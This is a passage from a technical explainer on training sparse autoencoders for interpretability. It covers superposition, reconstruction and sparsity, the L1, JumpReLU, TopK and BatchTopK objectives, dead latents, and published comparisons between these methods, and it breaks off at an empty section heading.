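# What sparse autoencoders are trained for: L0 and TopK objectives, reconstruction, sparsity and the geometry of feature directions

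## What a sparse autoencoder does and what can be asked of it

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal states of a larger one. It rewrites a vector of numbers from inside the larger network as a weighted sum of a few directions, drawn from a learned set of thousands or millions. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can name, such as French text or a mention of a dog, so that an opaque vector becomes a short list of properties. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies of SAEs, nearly all on language. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million directions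 on GPT-4.

### Activations and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer it holds one vector of numbers per token, called the activation. (Models that process images use patches of the image instead of tokens.) In Pythia-160M, a small open language model, an activation has 768 entries. In some layers, each entry is the output of an individual artificial neuron. Some neurons track one property of the input, but many respond to several unrelated properties, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic.

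*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out the explanation that motivates most work on SAEs. The linear representation hypothesis is that a network represents a feature, meaning some property of the input, as a direction in the space of activations. An activation is then a sum of such directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. The superposition hypothesis is that the network also represents more features than the space has dimensions. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions almost at right angles grows exponentially with $d$. Features whose directions overlap interfere with one another, because the presence of one slightly changes the reading along the other's direction. This interference does little harm if features are rare, since they seldom occur together.

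Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in networks small enough to inspect completely. They trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important, gave each its own axis and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80 percent of inputs, the network stored four as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. They warned that it was very unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

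Polysemantic neurons don't prove that features are in superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give a counterexample in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. If two features are at right angles, each aligned with one neuron, rotating the pair by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, but the features remain at right angles and don't overlap. Superposition depends on the feature directions, which nobody knows beforehand in a trained network.

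If the hypothesis is right, though, principal component analysis and its relatives return too few directions, since they can return at most as many as the space has dimensions. Researchers therefore look for an overcomplete dictionary, a set with more directions than the space has dimensions. For example, Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, trained dictionaries of 16,384 directions on the 768-dimensional activations of Pythia-160M, with about 40 directions in use at a time. The experimenter chooses the size of the dictionary, so it doesn't indicate how many features the network has. For that reason Shi and colleagues, like many others, call the units of an SAE "latents" and keep "feature" for whatever the network itself represents. Whether a given latent matches a feature has to be established separately.

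### From activation to code and back

Let $x$ be an activation with $d$ entries and let $n$ be the number of latents, with $n > d$. The basic SAE, as Gao and colleagues write it, is

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

The first equation is the encoder. $W_{\text{enc}}$ is an $n \times d$ matrix, so each latent has its own row of $d$ weights. The vector $b_{\text{pre}}$ has $d$ entries and shifts the activations towards zero, $b_{\text{enc}}$ has one entry per latent, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The result $z$ is the code, a list of $n$ coefficients, most of them zero. The latents with non-zero coefficients form the support, and their number is the L0 of that input. (Authors also use "L0" for the average over many inputs.)

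The second equation is the decoder. $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a $d \times n$ matrix whose $i$-th column $u_i$ is the direction for latent $i$. Multiplying it by the code adds up the active directions, weighted by the entries $z_i$, so $\hat{x} = b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_i z_i u_i$. The reconstruction error is the squared distance $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$.

A case with two dimensions and three latents can be worked out by hand. The directions are $u_1 = (1, 0)$, $u_2 = (-0.5, 0.87)$ and $u_3 = (-0.5, -0.87)$, which lie 120 degrees apart. The biases are zero, and the encoder's rows are the same three vectors. For the activation $(2, 0.2)$, the encoder computes the weighted sums $2$, $-0.83$ and $-1.17$. ReLU sets the negative sums to zero, so the code is $(2, 0, 0)$ and the decoder returns $(2, 0)$. L0 is 1 and the reconstruction error is $0.2^2 = 0.04$.

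The autoencoder reconstructs the activation $(1, 1.73)$ less accurately. This activation equals $2u_1 + 2u_2$, so the ideal code is $(2, 2, 0)$. The weighted sums are $1$, $1$ and $-2$, which give the code $(1, 1, 0)$. The support is right, but both coefficients are half what they should be, and the squared error is 1, a quarter of the activation's squared length. The coefficients are too small because $u_1$ and $u_2$ have an inner product of $-0.5$, so two units of latent 2 lower the weighted sum for latent 1 by one, and vice versa. This contribution from other latents is called cross-talk.

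An encoder need not reuse the decoder's directions, and in most SAEs it has its own weights. Here, the weights $(1, 0.58)$ for latent 1 would give the correct value of 2. But on $2u_1 + 2u_3$, where the correct value is also 2, the same weights give 0. Costa and Tolooshams make the general point that the ideal encoder weights depend on the support, while an SAE uses a single set of weights for every support.

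Raw reconstruction errors depend on how large the activations are, so researchers usually report explained variance,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that the SAE does no better than returning the average every time. Some authors report the fraction on the right instead, under the name normalised mean squared error. For a sense of typical values, *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compares several SAEs on DINOv2-B/14, a vision model. One with a TopK encoder, which keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients, reached an explained variance of 0.96 with 32 active latents. A plain ReLU version reached 0.93 with 29.

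### Why the directions have length one

The reconstruction does not determine the length of a decoder column. Doubling the column and halving its coefficient leaves their product unchanged, since $u_i z_i = (c\,u_i)(z_i / c)$ for any positive $c$. The encoder's weights can also be rescaled to compensate. *PhysSAE* (2026) describes a three-way degeneracy, in which the scale can be placed in the encoder, the code or the decoder.

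This freedom makes coefficients hard to compare. A coefficient of 1 on a long column changes the activation more than a coefficient of 1 on a short one. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that unit coefficients in two dictionaries need not amount to equal interventions (experiments in which a researcher alters a coefficient and watches the network's output). The L1 penalty used in early SAEs grows with the size of the coefficients, so training can also lower the penalty by lengthening the columns and shrinking the code, without changing the reconstruction. This doesn't lower an L0 penalty, because a non-zero coefficient is still non-zero after it is halved. Scale does matter with TopK, because the encoder ranks latents by size, so rescaling one latent can change which ones are kept.

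The standard remedy is to keep every column at length one, so that the coefficient carries all of the scale. Costa and Tolooshams describe the usual routine. Before each training step, the program removes the part of the gradient that points along the column, because that part would only change the column's length. After the step, it divides each column by its length to stop small drifts from building up. An SAE can also be normalised after training. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) rescales the decoder and adjusts the encoder's weights and biases to compensate, which leaves the output unchanged. A third option is to leave the column lengths free and penalise the product of coefficient and column length, which rescaling cannot lower.

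### Accuracy, sparsity and two kinds of readability

Someone who trains an SAE might want accurate reconstruction, few active latents, or interpretable directions. Explained variance measures reconstruction accuracy, and L0 counts the active latents. Accuracy and sparsity trade off because an extra latent can always be used to reduce the error, and reconstruction becomes trivial once the number of active latents approaches the dimension of the space.

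An SAE can do well on both reconstruction and sparsity and still learn nothing worth interpreting. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a direction for every possible activation, but that it would be "completely structure-less and uninteresting". In a finite, two-dimensional example, an SAE might have 360 directions spaced one degree apart. Every activation is then within half a degree of some direction, so a single latent can reconstruct it with an error below 0.01 percent of its squared length. But when an activation combines two features, the active latent points somewhere between them and shows only the activation's angle, not the two features that produced it.

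"Readable" covers two easily confused properties, linear readability and interpretability. Linear readability is how accurately a weighted sum of the activation's entries recovers one latent's coefficient. It matters because linear probes (simple classifiers that researchers fit to activations) and much of the network itself work by weighted sums. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, point out that linear readout of an overcomplete dictionary cannot be exact, because the directions cannot all be at right angles and some cross-talk must remain. Interpretability is how well a person, or a model used in place of one, can say what a latent responds to. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat such a description as a hypothesis and test whether it predicts the latent's behaviour on new inputs, including inputs that almost fit the description.

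A latent can be interpretable without being linearly readable. Shi and colleagues give the smallest example, with two features in a single dimension. Suppose French text adds 1 to the activation and a mention of a dog subtracts 1, and each occurs independently with probability $p$. Two ReLU latents, one for positive values and one for negative, recover both features except when they occur together and cancel. The explained variance for each feature is $1 - p/(1-p)$, or about 0.99 when each appears in 1% of inputs. A person could easily label these latents. Yet the best linear function of the activation explains only half of the variance of either feature, however rare the features are. So failing to read a feature linearly is only weak evidence that it is missing.

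The rotated pair from before shows the opposite case. If French text and dogs lie on two axes at right angles, but the dictionary has the two diagonals instead, a weighted sum still gives each diagonal's coefficient exactly, because the diagonals are also at right angles. But the latent on the diagonal between the two features responds to both French text and dogs, so anyone looking through its examples would find an unexplained mixture. Borobia and colleagues make a related point about leverage, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how far a direction stands apart from the rest of the dictionary. They note that a set of directions can have perfectly equal leverage "and still be useless".

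Sparsity does help with the diagonals. A French text with no dog in it needs two latents along the diagonals but only one along the original axes, so training for fewer active latents favours the directions a person could name. With different data, the preference could reverse. If French text and dogs always appeared together in equal measure, one latent along the mixed diagonal would be enough, while the original axes would need two. The number of active latents depends on which features occur together, regardless of whether anyone can describe the resulting latent.

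The same holds for the objective as a whole. In the general form that Lamsiyah and colleagues give, training minimises the average of

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(z),$$

where $\Omega$ measures how far the code is from sparse and $\lambda$ sets the price. TopK drops the second term and fixes the count inside the encoder. Either way the objective contains an error and some limit on activity. It has no term for the angles between directions, for coherence (the largest overlap between any two of them), or for a human reader. Gao and colleagues say outright that better reconstruction and sparsity are not the ultimate aim of an SAE. The question is therefore which of the desirable properties the training objective actually rewards, and whether either kind of readability follows from pressure on error and sparsity alone.

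## The objectives: an L0 penalty, a fixed TopK count, and the L1 penalty they replaced

Every SAE objective in common use approximates the same problem. Given a dictionary, find the code that reconstructs an activation best while using at most $k$ latents:

$$\min_{z}\ \|x - W_{\text{dec}}\,z\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|z\|_0 \le k,$$

where $\|z\|_0$ is the L0 of the code. (The bias $b_{\text{pre}}$ only shifts $x$, so the formula leaves it out.) The objectives differ in what they put in place of the count. That choice affects the size of the coefficients, the number of latents each input gets, and which latents learn anything at all.

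### Why SAEs don't solve the exact problem

If the support (the set of active latents) were known, finding the coefficients would be an ordinary least-squares fit. Choosing the support is hard because a dictionary of 16,384 directions contains more than $10^{120}$ different sets of 40. The latents also can't be chosen independently, because where directions overlap, the benefit of one latent depends on which others are active. Training changes the dictionary at every step, so the search would have to start again each time.

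*k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2014) describes how the older field of sparse coding dealt with this. A program finds approximate codes for a fixed dictionary, updates the dictionary, and repeats, which is slow even with greedy shortcuts. An SAE's encoder instead computes a weighted sum for each latent, the pre-activation $\pi_i$, and a simple rule such as ReLU turns it directly into a coefficient, so no search is needed.

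Gradient descent also can't minimize L0 directly. It adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, using the loss's derivative with respect to that weight. If a coefficient falls from 0.30 to 0.29, the latent is still active and L0 hasn't changed. The derivative of the count is zero everywhere except where a latent switches on or off, and there the count jumps and has no derivative. A plain count in the loss would therefore have no effect on training, however heavily it was weighted.

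### The L1 penalty and shrinkage

The ReLU SAEs of 2023 got around this by penalizing the sum of the coefficients instead of the number that are nonzero. Their loss is $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$, where the sum is the L1 norm of the code because the coefficients are never negative. The penalty has a constant gradient of $\lambda$ for each active coefficient, so gradient descent can reduce the coefficient all the way to zero.

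Unfortunately the pull also acts on coefficients that ought to stay. Take a single latent whose direction has length one, and suppose the true coefficient is 1. With $\lambda = 1$, training minimises

$$(1-a)^2 + a$$

over the coefficient $a$. The derivative is $-2(1-a) + 1$, which is zero at $a = 1/2$. The SAE has found the right direction and could reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the lowest loss is at half the true value, with a squared error of $1/4$. More training doesn't help, since it only brings the coefficient closer to $1/2$. For a true value $s$ and any $\lambda$, the minimum is at $s - \lambda/2$ when $s$ exceeds $\lambda/2$, and at zero otherwise. This is shrinkage. Every surviving coefficient loses the same amount, so small ones lose proportionally more: with $\lambda = 1$, a value of 10 becomes 9.5, but a value of 0.6 becomes 0.1.

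Gao and colleagues looked for shrinkage in trained SAEs. They ran the encoder, fixed the set of active latents, and searched for the non-negative coefficients that minimized the error with those latents. In ReLU models, the optimized coefficients were larger on average than the encoder's, as the calculation predicts. In TopK models, which have no L1 penalty, the corrections were smaller and not biased upwards. But correcting the coefficients closed only part of the gap in error between the two kinds of SAE, so the ReLU models must also have had worse sets of active latents, worse directions, or both.

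Part of the trouble with supports comes from ReLU. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) illustrates this with a latent whose pre-activation is high when its feature is present and low, but not always negative, when the feature is absent. Cross-talk from other latents easily produces these small positive values, and ReLU passes them through as false positives, which raises L0. Lowering the encoder's bias removes them but also reduces the genuine activations by the same amount, because with ReLU the bias affects both whether a latent is active and how strong its activation is.

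Gated SAEs, an earlier design by some of the same researchers, use one part of the encoder to select the active latents and another to estimate their coefficients. They are still trained with an L1 penalty. According to Shi and colleagues, gated SAEs improved sparsity by roughly a factor of two over the ReLU baseline. If the two parts share their weights up to a rescaling of each latent, the gated encoder is mathematically the same as the JumpReLU encoder described next.

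### An L0 penalty with a learned threshold

An L0 penalty adds a fixed amount $\lambda$ to the loss for each active latent, whatever its coefficient. With one latent, the loss is $(s-a)^2 + \lambda$ if the latent is active and $s^2$ if it isn't. Since the penalty is the same for any active value, the best one is $a = s$, which leaves a loss of $\lambda$. The best solution therefore keeps $s$ unchanged if $s^2 > \lambda$ and drops it otherwise. With $\lambda = 1/4$, the cut-off is 0.5, the same as for the L1 penalty with $\lambda = 1$. Both penalties reduce a value of 0.4 to zero, but the L0 penalty leaves 0.6 unchanged, while the L1 penalty reduces it to 0.1. *AbsTopK* (2025) generalises this contrast by proving that ReLU solves a problem of this kind with an L1 penalty, while JumpReLU and TopK solve it with an L0 penalty.

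JumpReLU is a rule that behaves like the L0 solution. Each latent has its own positive threshold $\theta_i$. The coefficient equals the pre-activation if $\pi_i > \theta_i$, and zero otherwise. Rajamanoharan and colleagues train the SAE on

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,\|z\|_0 .$$

The thresholds are hard to learn from this loss, although the loss itself is easy to compute. A slight change in $\theta_i$ does not change the loss for a given activation unless $\pi_i$ lies right at the threshold.

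Their way out is to consider the average loss over all the data. Raising $\theta_i$ slightly switches the latent off for the few activations whose pre-activations lie just above it, so the average loss changes smoothly even though the loss on each activation jumps. Its derivative is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\,2\theta_i\,u_i\cdot(x-\hat{x})\,\big|\,\pi_i=\theta_i\big] - \lambda\Big)\,p_i(\theta_i).$$

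The expectation is the error added by dropping the latent at the threshold, $\lambda$ is the L0 penalty this avoids, and $p_i(\theta_i)$ measures how often pre-activations fall there. If dropping the latent adds more error than the penalty it avoids, gradient descent lowers the threshold. For a latent that overlaps with no other, $2\theta_i\,u_i\cdot(x-\hat{x})$ is $2\theta_i^2$ just below the threshold, where the latent is missing from the reconstruction, and zero just above it. These two values average to $\theta_i^2$, so the threshold settles where $\theta_i^2 = \lambda$, as in the one-latent calculation.

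A batch of training data contains almost no pre-activations exactly at the threshold, so the program uses all those within a narrow window around it. It computes the code and the loss with the true, discontinuous rule. When computing gradients, it substitutes an invented derivative with respect to $\theta_i$. If $\pi_i$ lies in a window of width $\varepsilon$ centred on the threshold, the derivative is $-\theta_i/\varepsilon$ for the coefficient and $-1/\varepsilon$ for the count. Outside the window both are zero. This is called a straight-through estimator, and averaging it over a batch gives an estimate of the derivative above. A narrow window catches few pre-activations and gives noisy estimates, while a wide one includes pre-activations that carry little information about the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues set the width, or bandwidth, to 0.001 for activations scaled to a mean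 square of 1.

In this scheme the L0 penalty trains only the thresholds. The encoder's weights and the decoder's directions receive gradients from the reconstruction error alone.

We can't predict from the coefficient $\lambda$ how many latents will be active, so hitting a particular L0 means training several SAEs with different coefficients. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also give a variant that replaces the penalty with $\lambda\,(\|z\|_0/L_0^{\text{target}} - 1)^2$, which grows as L0 moves away from a chosen target. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses this variant to train JumpReLU SAEs on three language models, with targets of 80 and 160 and still with a bandwidth of 0.001.

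#### Anthropic's revision

Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, describe how researchers at the AI company Anthropic changed the recipe. They kept the JumpReLU rule and replaced the penalty with

$$\lambda_S \sum_i \tanh\big(c\,z_i\,\|u_i\|\big), \qquad c = 4,$$

where the columns $u_i$ may have any length during training. The tanh function rises steeply from zero and then levels off at 1. With a column of length one, a coefficient of 0.1 costs 0.38 of the full price, a coefficient of 0.5 costs 0.96, and anything above 1 costs practically all of it. Large coefficients therefore feel almost no pull and hardly shrink, as with a count, while small ones still feel a slope towards zero, as with L1. Jermyn, Templeton and colleagues, in *Tanh Penalty in Dictionary Learning*, had earlier put this penalty forward as an alternative to L1.

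The revised recipe also lets the straight-through gradient reach all of the SAE's parameters, so the encoder's weights also receive gradient when a pre-activation is near the threshold. The bandwidth is 2, far wider than 0.001 even after allowing for the different scaling of the activations. A small extra term, the pre-act loss, penalises latents that stay inactive, which gives them some gradient on every input. Training begins with about 10,000 latents active per activation and no sparsity penalty. $\lambda_S$ then rises steadily over the whole run to a final value of 10 to 20.

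Conerly and colleagues say that they did not test all of these choices separately. A practitioner's post, *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, says that most people ignored the revision at first because it came without code, benchmarks or a theoretical justification. Most were already using BatchTopK, which is easier to train. The post recommends the new recipe to anyone who had given up on JumpReLU, but it draws on experience, which can't show which of the changes matter.

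### TopK

TopK takes the count out of the loss altogether. Makhzani and Frey introduced it for images of handwritten digits and toys, under the name k-sparse autoencoder, and Gao and colleagues adapted it to language models. One training step has four parts:

1. Compute the pre-activations $\pi = W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})$.
2. Keep the $k$ largest and set all the others to zero. This is the code $z$.
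3. Decode $z$ into $\hat{x}$ and compute the squared error $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$.
4. Work out the gradients through the $k$ latents that were kept, and update their weights.

With no penalty there is nothing to shrink the coefficients, and the experimenter sets L0 directly. Gao and colleagues point out that their encoder is equivalent to JumpReLU with a threshold that moves from one activation to the next, so that exactly $k$ latents pass. (They also apply a ReLU, but the $k$ largest pre-activations are almost always positive anyway.)

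Of the latents, TopK updates only those in the support of a given activation. For a latent $i$ in the support, the gradient for its direction is $-2z_i(x-\hat{x})$, and the gradient for its encoder weights is $-2\,\big(u_i\cdot(x-\hat{x})\big)\,(x-b_{\text{pre}})$. An update moves the direction towards the reconstruction error $x-\hat{x}$ and raises or lowers the latent's future pre-activations on similar inputs. Both gradients are zero for a latent outside the support. No term compares the chosen support with the alternatives, so the update doesn't reflect whether latent 7 would have given a better reconstruction than latent 3.

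#### When the largest pre-activations are the right ones

Makhzani and Frey proved a condition under which the selection is certain to be correct. Suppose that an activation is an exact sum of $k$ directions, with positive coefficients from $z_1$ (the largest) down to $z_k$ (the smallest), and that the encoder reuses the decoder's directions. If the dictionary's coherence $\mu$, the largest overlap between two directions, satisfies

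$$k\mu \le \frac{z_k}{2z_1},$$

then the $k$ largest pre-activations belong to the true support. Cross-talk can take at most $k\mu z_1$ from a latent that belongs there and can add at most $k\mu z_1$ to one that doesn't, so under this condition the two groups can't change places.

At realistic sizes, the guarantee covers only a few active latents. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates artificial activations from 16,384 known feature directions in 768 dimensions. Each direction's overlap with its nearest neighbour averages about 0.15, so the coherence is at least that high. Even if all the coefficients are equal, $k\mu \le 1/2$ then allows at most three active latents. TopK can work with far more because the theorem assumes the worst case, in which all the cross-talk adds up and none of it cancels.

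Makhzani and Frey drew the stronger conclusion that the dictionary must have become sufficiently incoherent once the reconstruction error has gone to zero, because the selection then succeeds. This would mean that TopK rewards well-separated directions without any term for them, but it doesn't follow, because their condition is sufficient and not necessary. The 360 directions spaced one degree apart are a counterexample. Their coherence is nearly 1, well above the limit of $1/2$ for $k=1$, yet picking the largest pre-activation always finds the closest direction and leaves almost no error.

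#### Dead latents and the auxiliary loss

A latent that is never in the top $k$ receives no gradient, so its weights don't change. The selected latents keep adapting to the data, so the imbalance grows. Makhzani and Frey saw this early in training when $k$ was small. A few hidden units each became tied to a group of similar images, further training reinforced them, and the rest stayed dead. The researchers solved this by lowering $k$ from 100 to 15 over the first half of training, so that every unit had a good chance of being selected early on.

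The problem gets worse as SAEs get larger. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it hasn't been active for 10 million tokens, and they found that up to 90 percent of latents were dead without countermeasures. An earlier SAE with 34 million latents, trained at Anthropic, had only 12 million alive. Dead latents waste computation and raise the error. They also complicate the study of a dictionary's geometry, because a dead latent's direction no longer changes with the data and may be little more than a leftover from its random initialization.

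Two measures together removed most of the dead latents in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. They start each latent with encoder weights parallel to its decoder direction, so that from the outset a latent responds to the activations it can help reconstruct. The two sets of weights are free to drift apart afterwards. They also add an auxiliary loss, called AuxK, which gives dead latents something to learn from. The program takes the error $e = x - \hat{x}$ that the live latents leave behind, finds the dead latents with the largest pre-activations (typically 512 of them), and decodes these into an approximation $\hat{e}$ of the error. The full loss is

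$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha\,\|e-\hat{e}\|^2,$$

with $\alpha$ usually $1/32$. The second term pulls dead latents towards structure that the live ones have missed, until some of them are useful enough to enter the top $k$ on their own. It adds about 10 percent to the cost of training. In the largest SAE, with 16 million latents, only 7 percent were dead at the end.

AuxK resembles an earlier method called ghost grads. Jermyn and colleagues report that ghost grads gave a big improvement on one-layer language models but made little difference on larger ones, and that they don't understand well when or why the method helps.

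A training recipe that keeps most latents in use when $k$ is small can leave most of them unused when $k$ is large. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports the share of TopK latents that were active at least once on the evaluation data in three configurations. With 40 latents active per input, the shares were 99.9, 99.1 and 87.6 percent. With about 640 active, they were 23.3, 6.8 and 2.6 percent, and JumpReLU SAEs at a similar L0 did no better. This fits an observation by Gao and colleagues that as $k$ approaches the dimension of the activations, an SAE can rely on a small set of latents that are active most of the time, much as principal component analysis does.

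### BatchTopK

TopK gives every activation the same number of latents, whether the activation is simple or complicated. Gao and colleagues listed this as a limitation of their method and said they would rather constrain the average. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) does this by pooling the pre-activations from a batch of $B$ activations, keeping the $B \times k$ largest and setting the others to zero. The batch uses an average of $k$ latents per activation, but one activation may use many more than another. The rest of the training, including the auxiliary loss, is the same as for TopK.

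The SAEs used a single latent for some activations and more than 80 for others. Many of the activations with very few latents came from the marker at the start of each text, which carries almost no information. TopK would still have used $k$ latents for that marker.

The rule makes the code for one activation depend on what else is in the batch. To remove this dependence after training, Bussmann and colleagues find the smallest coefficient kept in each of a number of batches and average these values to get a threshold $\theta$. The SAE then keeps every pre-activation above $\theta$, like a JumpReLU encoder with one threshold for all latents. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same procedure and calls the thresholded form equivalent, but this is only approximately true. The cut-off varies from batch to batch during training, whereas the fixed threshold yields an average of $k$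 active latents only on data that resemble the training batches, so L0 would rise on unusually complex texts.

BatchTopK also differs from JumpReLU in using a single threshold, whereas JumpReLU learns one for each latent. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) notes that BatchTopK has no gradient that directly changes its threshold. The BatchTopK threshold fell as L0 rose, as expected, because a lower threshold lets more latents through. The JumpReLU thresholds rose instead, perhaps to offset encoder biases that were also rising, and they varied more from latent to latent.

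### Why a price and a limit are not interchangeable

No choice of $\lambda$ makes an L0 penalty equivalent to TopK, although in many optimisation problems every limit on a quantity has a corresponding penalty that gives the same solution.

An L0 penalty lets the number of active features vary between inputs, while TopK fixes it for each one. For example, two activations might be sums of orthogonal unit directions, with coefficients 3, 2 and 1 in the first and 3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the second. TopK with $k=2$ keeps the two largest in each, for a total squared error of $1^2 + 0.1^2 = 1.01$. An L0 penalty with $\lambda = 0.5$ keeps every coefficient whose square exceeds 0.5, which means all three in the first activation and one in the second. This also averages two per activation, but the error is only $0.2^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.05$. BatchTopK would make the same choice as the penalty, because it keeps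 the four largest values across both activations. TopK's fixed count therefore increases the error when activations differ in complexity, but it guarantees that no input uses more than $k$ features.

The other reason concerns a single activation. Penalties and limits are equivalent only under convexity, which here would require each additional latent to reduce the error by no more than the previous one did. Overlapping directions can violate this. In the two-dimensional dictionary with directions 120 degrees apart, take the activation $2u_1 + 2u_2$, whose squared length is 4. The error is 4 with no latents, 3 with the best single latent, and zero with both. With a penalty of $\lambda$ for each latent used, the totals are $4$, $3+\lambda$ and $2\lambda$. One latent would be the best choice only if $\lambda$ were both below 1 and above 3, which is impossible. As the penalty rises past 2, the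 solution jumps from two latents to none. TopK with $k=1$ still returns one latent, though it reconstructs the activation poorly. A trained encoder only approximates the exact minimum, so the jump would be less clean in practice.

An L0 penalty can also miss its target during training, whereas TopK and BatchTopK set L0 directly. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes experiments that added random noise to the pre-activations of JumpReLU SAEs with a target L0 of 256. At the two highest noise levels, L0 ended at 122 and 203, because the noise pushed pre-activations below their thresholds faster than the penalty could lower the thresholds. At another noise level, L0 was 30 percent above the target. Comparing objectives at equal L0 requires correcting for this drift, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did with a controller that adjusted the penalty coefficient throughout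 training.

An SAE trained with a fixed count becomes fitted to that count. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs with one $k$ and then ran them with another. The error continued to fall for values slightly above the training $k$ and then became substantially worse, so the next latents in the ranking did not usefully refine the reconstruction. Training on a sum of two TopK losses, one with $k$ and one with $4k$ at an eighth of the weight, removed the problem but slightly increased the error at $k$ itself. ReLU SAEs didn't have the problem in the same form. Training a ReLU SAE with a weak L1 penalty and discarding its smallest coefficients afterwards sometimes worked better than training with a stronger penalty.

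### How the objectives compare

Comparisons in 2024 showed that L1 was the worse choice for reconstruction. On GPT-2 small, with 32,768 latents, Gao and colleagues found that TopK had a lower error than the ReLU baseline at the same L0 and about the same error as gated SAEs. At 128 active latents, its advantage over ReLU grew with dictionary size. TopK did even better when they put the reconstructions back into the language model and measured how much worse the model predicted text.

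They also fitted a formula for the error of TopK SAEs on GPT-4, as a function of the number of latents $n$ and the number active $k$:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\,\ln k\,\ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}.$$

The first term falls as the dictionary size $n$ grows, and falls faster when $k$ is larger. The second term doesn't depend on $n$. It is about 0.20 for $k = 32$, so according to the fit, roughly a fifth of the variance would remain unexplained however large the dictionary. Gao and colleagues suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure, or unstructured noise, that a sparse sum can't capture. The formula holds only when $k$ is small compared with the dimension of the activations.

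How serious the remaining error looks depends on how it is measured. When Gao and colleagues substituted the 16-million-latent SAE's reconstructions into GPT-4, the model kept 98.2 percent of its performance relative to setting the activations to zero, a baseline that is very easy to beat. By their preferred measure, the model with the substituted reconstructions predicted text about as well as one trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute.

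Rajamanoharan and colleagues then compared JumpReLU with TopK and gated SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, a larger open model, using about 131,000 latents and 8 billion training tokens. JumpReLU matched TopK and often beat it slightly, and it consistently beat gated SAEs. JumpReLU and TopK both produced more latents that are active on over 10 percent of tokens than gated SAEs did, though these never exceeded 0.06 percent of the dictionary. A few months later, Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK had a lower reconstruction error than both TopK and JumpReLU on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. But on Gemma, BatchTopK harmed the model's predictions less than JumpReLU only at the smallest count, $k=16$.

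Each of these groups was testing its own method. Shi and colleagues caution that the comparisons of gated and TopK SAEs use different dictionary sizes, measures of accuracy and treatments of dead latents, and report conflicting findings on dead latents. Bussmann and colleagues object that the JumpReLU evaluation compared SAEs with noticeably different L0. The ranking of the newer objectives in 2024 is therefore uncertain, but their advantage over L1 is large enough to hold despite such differences.

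*Rational Sparse Autoencoder* later confirmed that advantage. A TopK SAE with 80 active latents had a mean squared error of 1.91, while a ReLU SAE with 79 had an error of 3.04. The ReLU SAE needed 224 active latents to get down to 1.98. The gap was similar in the two other configurations.

Since 2025, researchers have compared SAEs on more than reconstruction. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained over 200 SAEs with seven training methods and scored them on eight measures, including how well single latents detect known concepts and whether unrelated concepts stay separate. Lower reconstruction error at a given L0 did not reliably lead to better scores on the other measures. Matryoshka BatchTopK scored best on five of the eight measures, though it did slightly worse than others on reconstruction. It selects latents the same way as BatchTopK but trains nested portions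 of the dictionary (the first few latents, then a larger group, and so on) to reconstruct the activation independently.

The true features of a language model aren't known, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested SAEs on their artificial data, where they are. They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents at several values of L0 and repeated each run with five random seeds. JumpReLU and BatchTopK were nearly equal, both in reconstruction and in how well their latents matched the true features. Matryoshka SAEs again had the best latents but poor reconstruction. The best reconstruction came from a method that chooses latents one at a time, each to fit what the previous ones left over, but its latents matched the true features poorly. L1 SAEs recovered the true directions better than all the others only when the strength of each feature varied a great deal between inputs. Artificial data are simpler than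 real activations, but they should suit SAEs well, since every feature really is a direction. If better reconstruction doesn't bring better latents even here, the 2024 results aren't evidence that the newer objectives find truer features.

### What each objective controls

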